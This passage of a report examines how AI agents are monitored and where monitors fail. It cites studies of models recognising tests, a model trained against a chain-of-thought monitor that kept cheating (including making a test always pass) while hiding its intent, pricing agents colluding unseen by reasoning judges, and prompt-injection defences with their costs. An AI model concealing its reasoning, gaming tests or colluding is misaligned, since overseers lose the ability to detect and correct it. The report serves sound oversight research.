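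The controls are also limited. The table compares altered models with unaltered ones, and altering a model's weights can affect its refusals for reasons unrelated to tests. An alteration of the same size in a random direction would control for this, as a neutral sentence does in an experiment on notices. The effect appeared only in the tasks that used a tool. On two other sets of requests, for written answers, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in how often the models complied, though they suspect that their judge was too unreliable to detect one.

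Models are recognising tests more often, and the signs are getting harder to see. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. In the internal activations of its later Mythos model, the company found signs of test recognition in 7.6% of audit turns, mostly where the model's reasoning didn't mention a test. An operator that searches its traces for remarks about monitoring could likewise miss many sessions in which monitoring changed the agent's behaviour. Comparing outcomes between randomly assigned arms avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent writes about the monitor.

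Training can also tie a model's good behaviour to particular wording. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 behaved deceptively on paraphrased versions of a published test but not on the original prompts, and took this as a sign that training had fitted the model to those prompts. A model could similarly learn to behave well only when a monitoring notice uses familiar wording, so an operator should try several wordings before concluding that a notice works.

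### Training a model against its monitor

Unlike a notice, which affects one session, training affects every later session. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes what happened when OpenAI trained a model to avoid setting off a monitor. The model worked on programming tasks in which it could earn a reward by cheating, while GPT-4o read its chain of thought. OpenAI trained one version normally and another with a lower reward whenever GPT-4o flagged its reasoning.

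The penalised version cheated less than the normally trained version and completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating because the model's reasoning no longer revealed its intent. This comparison is stronger evidence than most of the studies of notices because it shows what would have happened without the penalty.

In this experiment, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, the monitor read only the model's reasoning. A monitor that also read the code might have caught some of the cases this one missed, such as one in which the model changed a test so that it would always pass. The researchers also found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a model stronger than itself. A developer that penalises a model for reasoning that reveals misbehaviour therefore risks losing a useful and relatively cheap monitor.

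The result also makes a fall in alarms ambiguous. Suppose the shop's agent makes 50 bad payments a day, and the judge catches 40 of them. The company then trains the agent to avoid the judge's alarms. Bad payments fall to 30, but the judge now catches only three. The number caught has fallen by more than 90%, while the number missed has risen from 10 to 27. To notice this, the company needs a check that wasn't used in the training, such as the automatic comparison of refund and order accounts.

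As described earlier, Anthropic accidentally used private reasoning in its rewards. The error affected the Mythos and Opus 4.7 models, and the company raised it as a concern for both. Measuring how much it changed them would require a version of each model trained without the error, like the normally trained version in OpenAI's experiment.

OpenAI's later paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models have difficulty controlling their reasoning and presents this as reassuring for safety. If models cannot easily control their reasoning on demand, a monitoring notice alone is less likely to produce the concealment that came from training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how useful a model's reasoning is to a monitor and examined how this changes with more reinforcement learning. A developer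 could run such tests before and after each round of training to see whether its monitors are becoming less effective.

An agent's reasoning can also be a poor guide to its behaviour when nobody has penalised the reasoning. In the pricing experiment, the researchers altered the agents' internal activations to make them compete or collude. Profits ranged from 0.01 (almost full competition) to 0.78 (most of the way to monopoly), yet a model that read the agents' reasoning put the average probability of collusion at between 32% and 34% throughout. None of the seven judge models in a repeat of the test tracked the change in behaviour either, although it was visible in the prices.

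The small model in this experiment was deliberately altered, so the result does not show how often a model's behaviour doesn't match its reasoning in normal use. But it gives the example company another reason to have its judge examine what the agent did with the customer's money, as well as how the agent explained the decision.

### Fining agents and blocking their actions

A monitor can also penalize agents during a session. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* added a "warden", a copy of the pricing agents' own model that could fine them. Profits were 0.39 with the warden and 0.44 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The fines took a few per cent of the firms' profits and had no clearer effect than the notices. The warden was a small model, so a better judge of collusion might have deterred the agents more.

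Blocking is more forceful because it stops the action. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, tested it on OpenClaw, an agent system that runs on people's own computers and can execute commands there. They attacked the system with malicious instructions, with and without a set of defences that included checks on proposed actions. The defences lowered the attack success rate by ten percentage points. They also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 93% to 89% and raised the median response time from 420 to 468 milliseconds.

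The drop from 93% to 89% is too large for chance to explain, but both figures come from a system under attack, so it doesn't measure the effect of blocking on ordinary work. An attack can disrupt legitimate tasks, and a defence that stops it may let some of them succeed, so the drop could be larger on ordinary traffic. It could also be smaller, because malicious text can make a legitimate task look suspicious, and without that text the defences might block fewer tasks by mistake.

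Jamshidi and colleagues counted the legitimate tasks that agents completed without unjustified blocking, so a wrongly blocked task counts against the defences even if the agent finishes it another way. They also tested the defences as a package, so the effect of blocking cannot be separated from the effects of the other measures. A cleaner test would use ordinary tasks, switch only the blocking on and off, and count every task that the agent completed correctly, by whatever route.

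A loss of four percentage points could be acceptable in one class of traffic and far too high in another. If blocking reduced success by that much on the shop's payments, 40 more of the 1,000 daily payment sessions would fail, but a check that caught 80% of defects would also stop 40 bad payments a day. The company might accept one failed session for each bad payment stopped, especially if staff could complete the failed ones. With the same loss on lookups, 3,600 more sessions would fail each day to prevent at most 90 defects.
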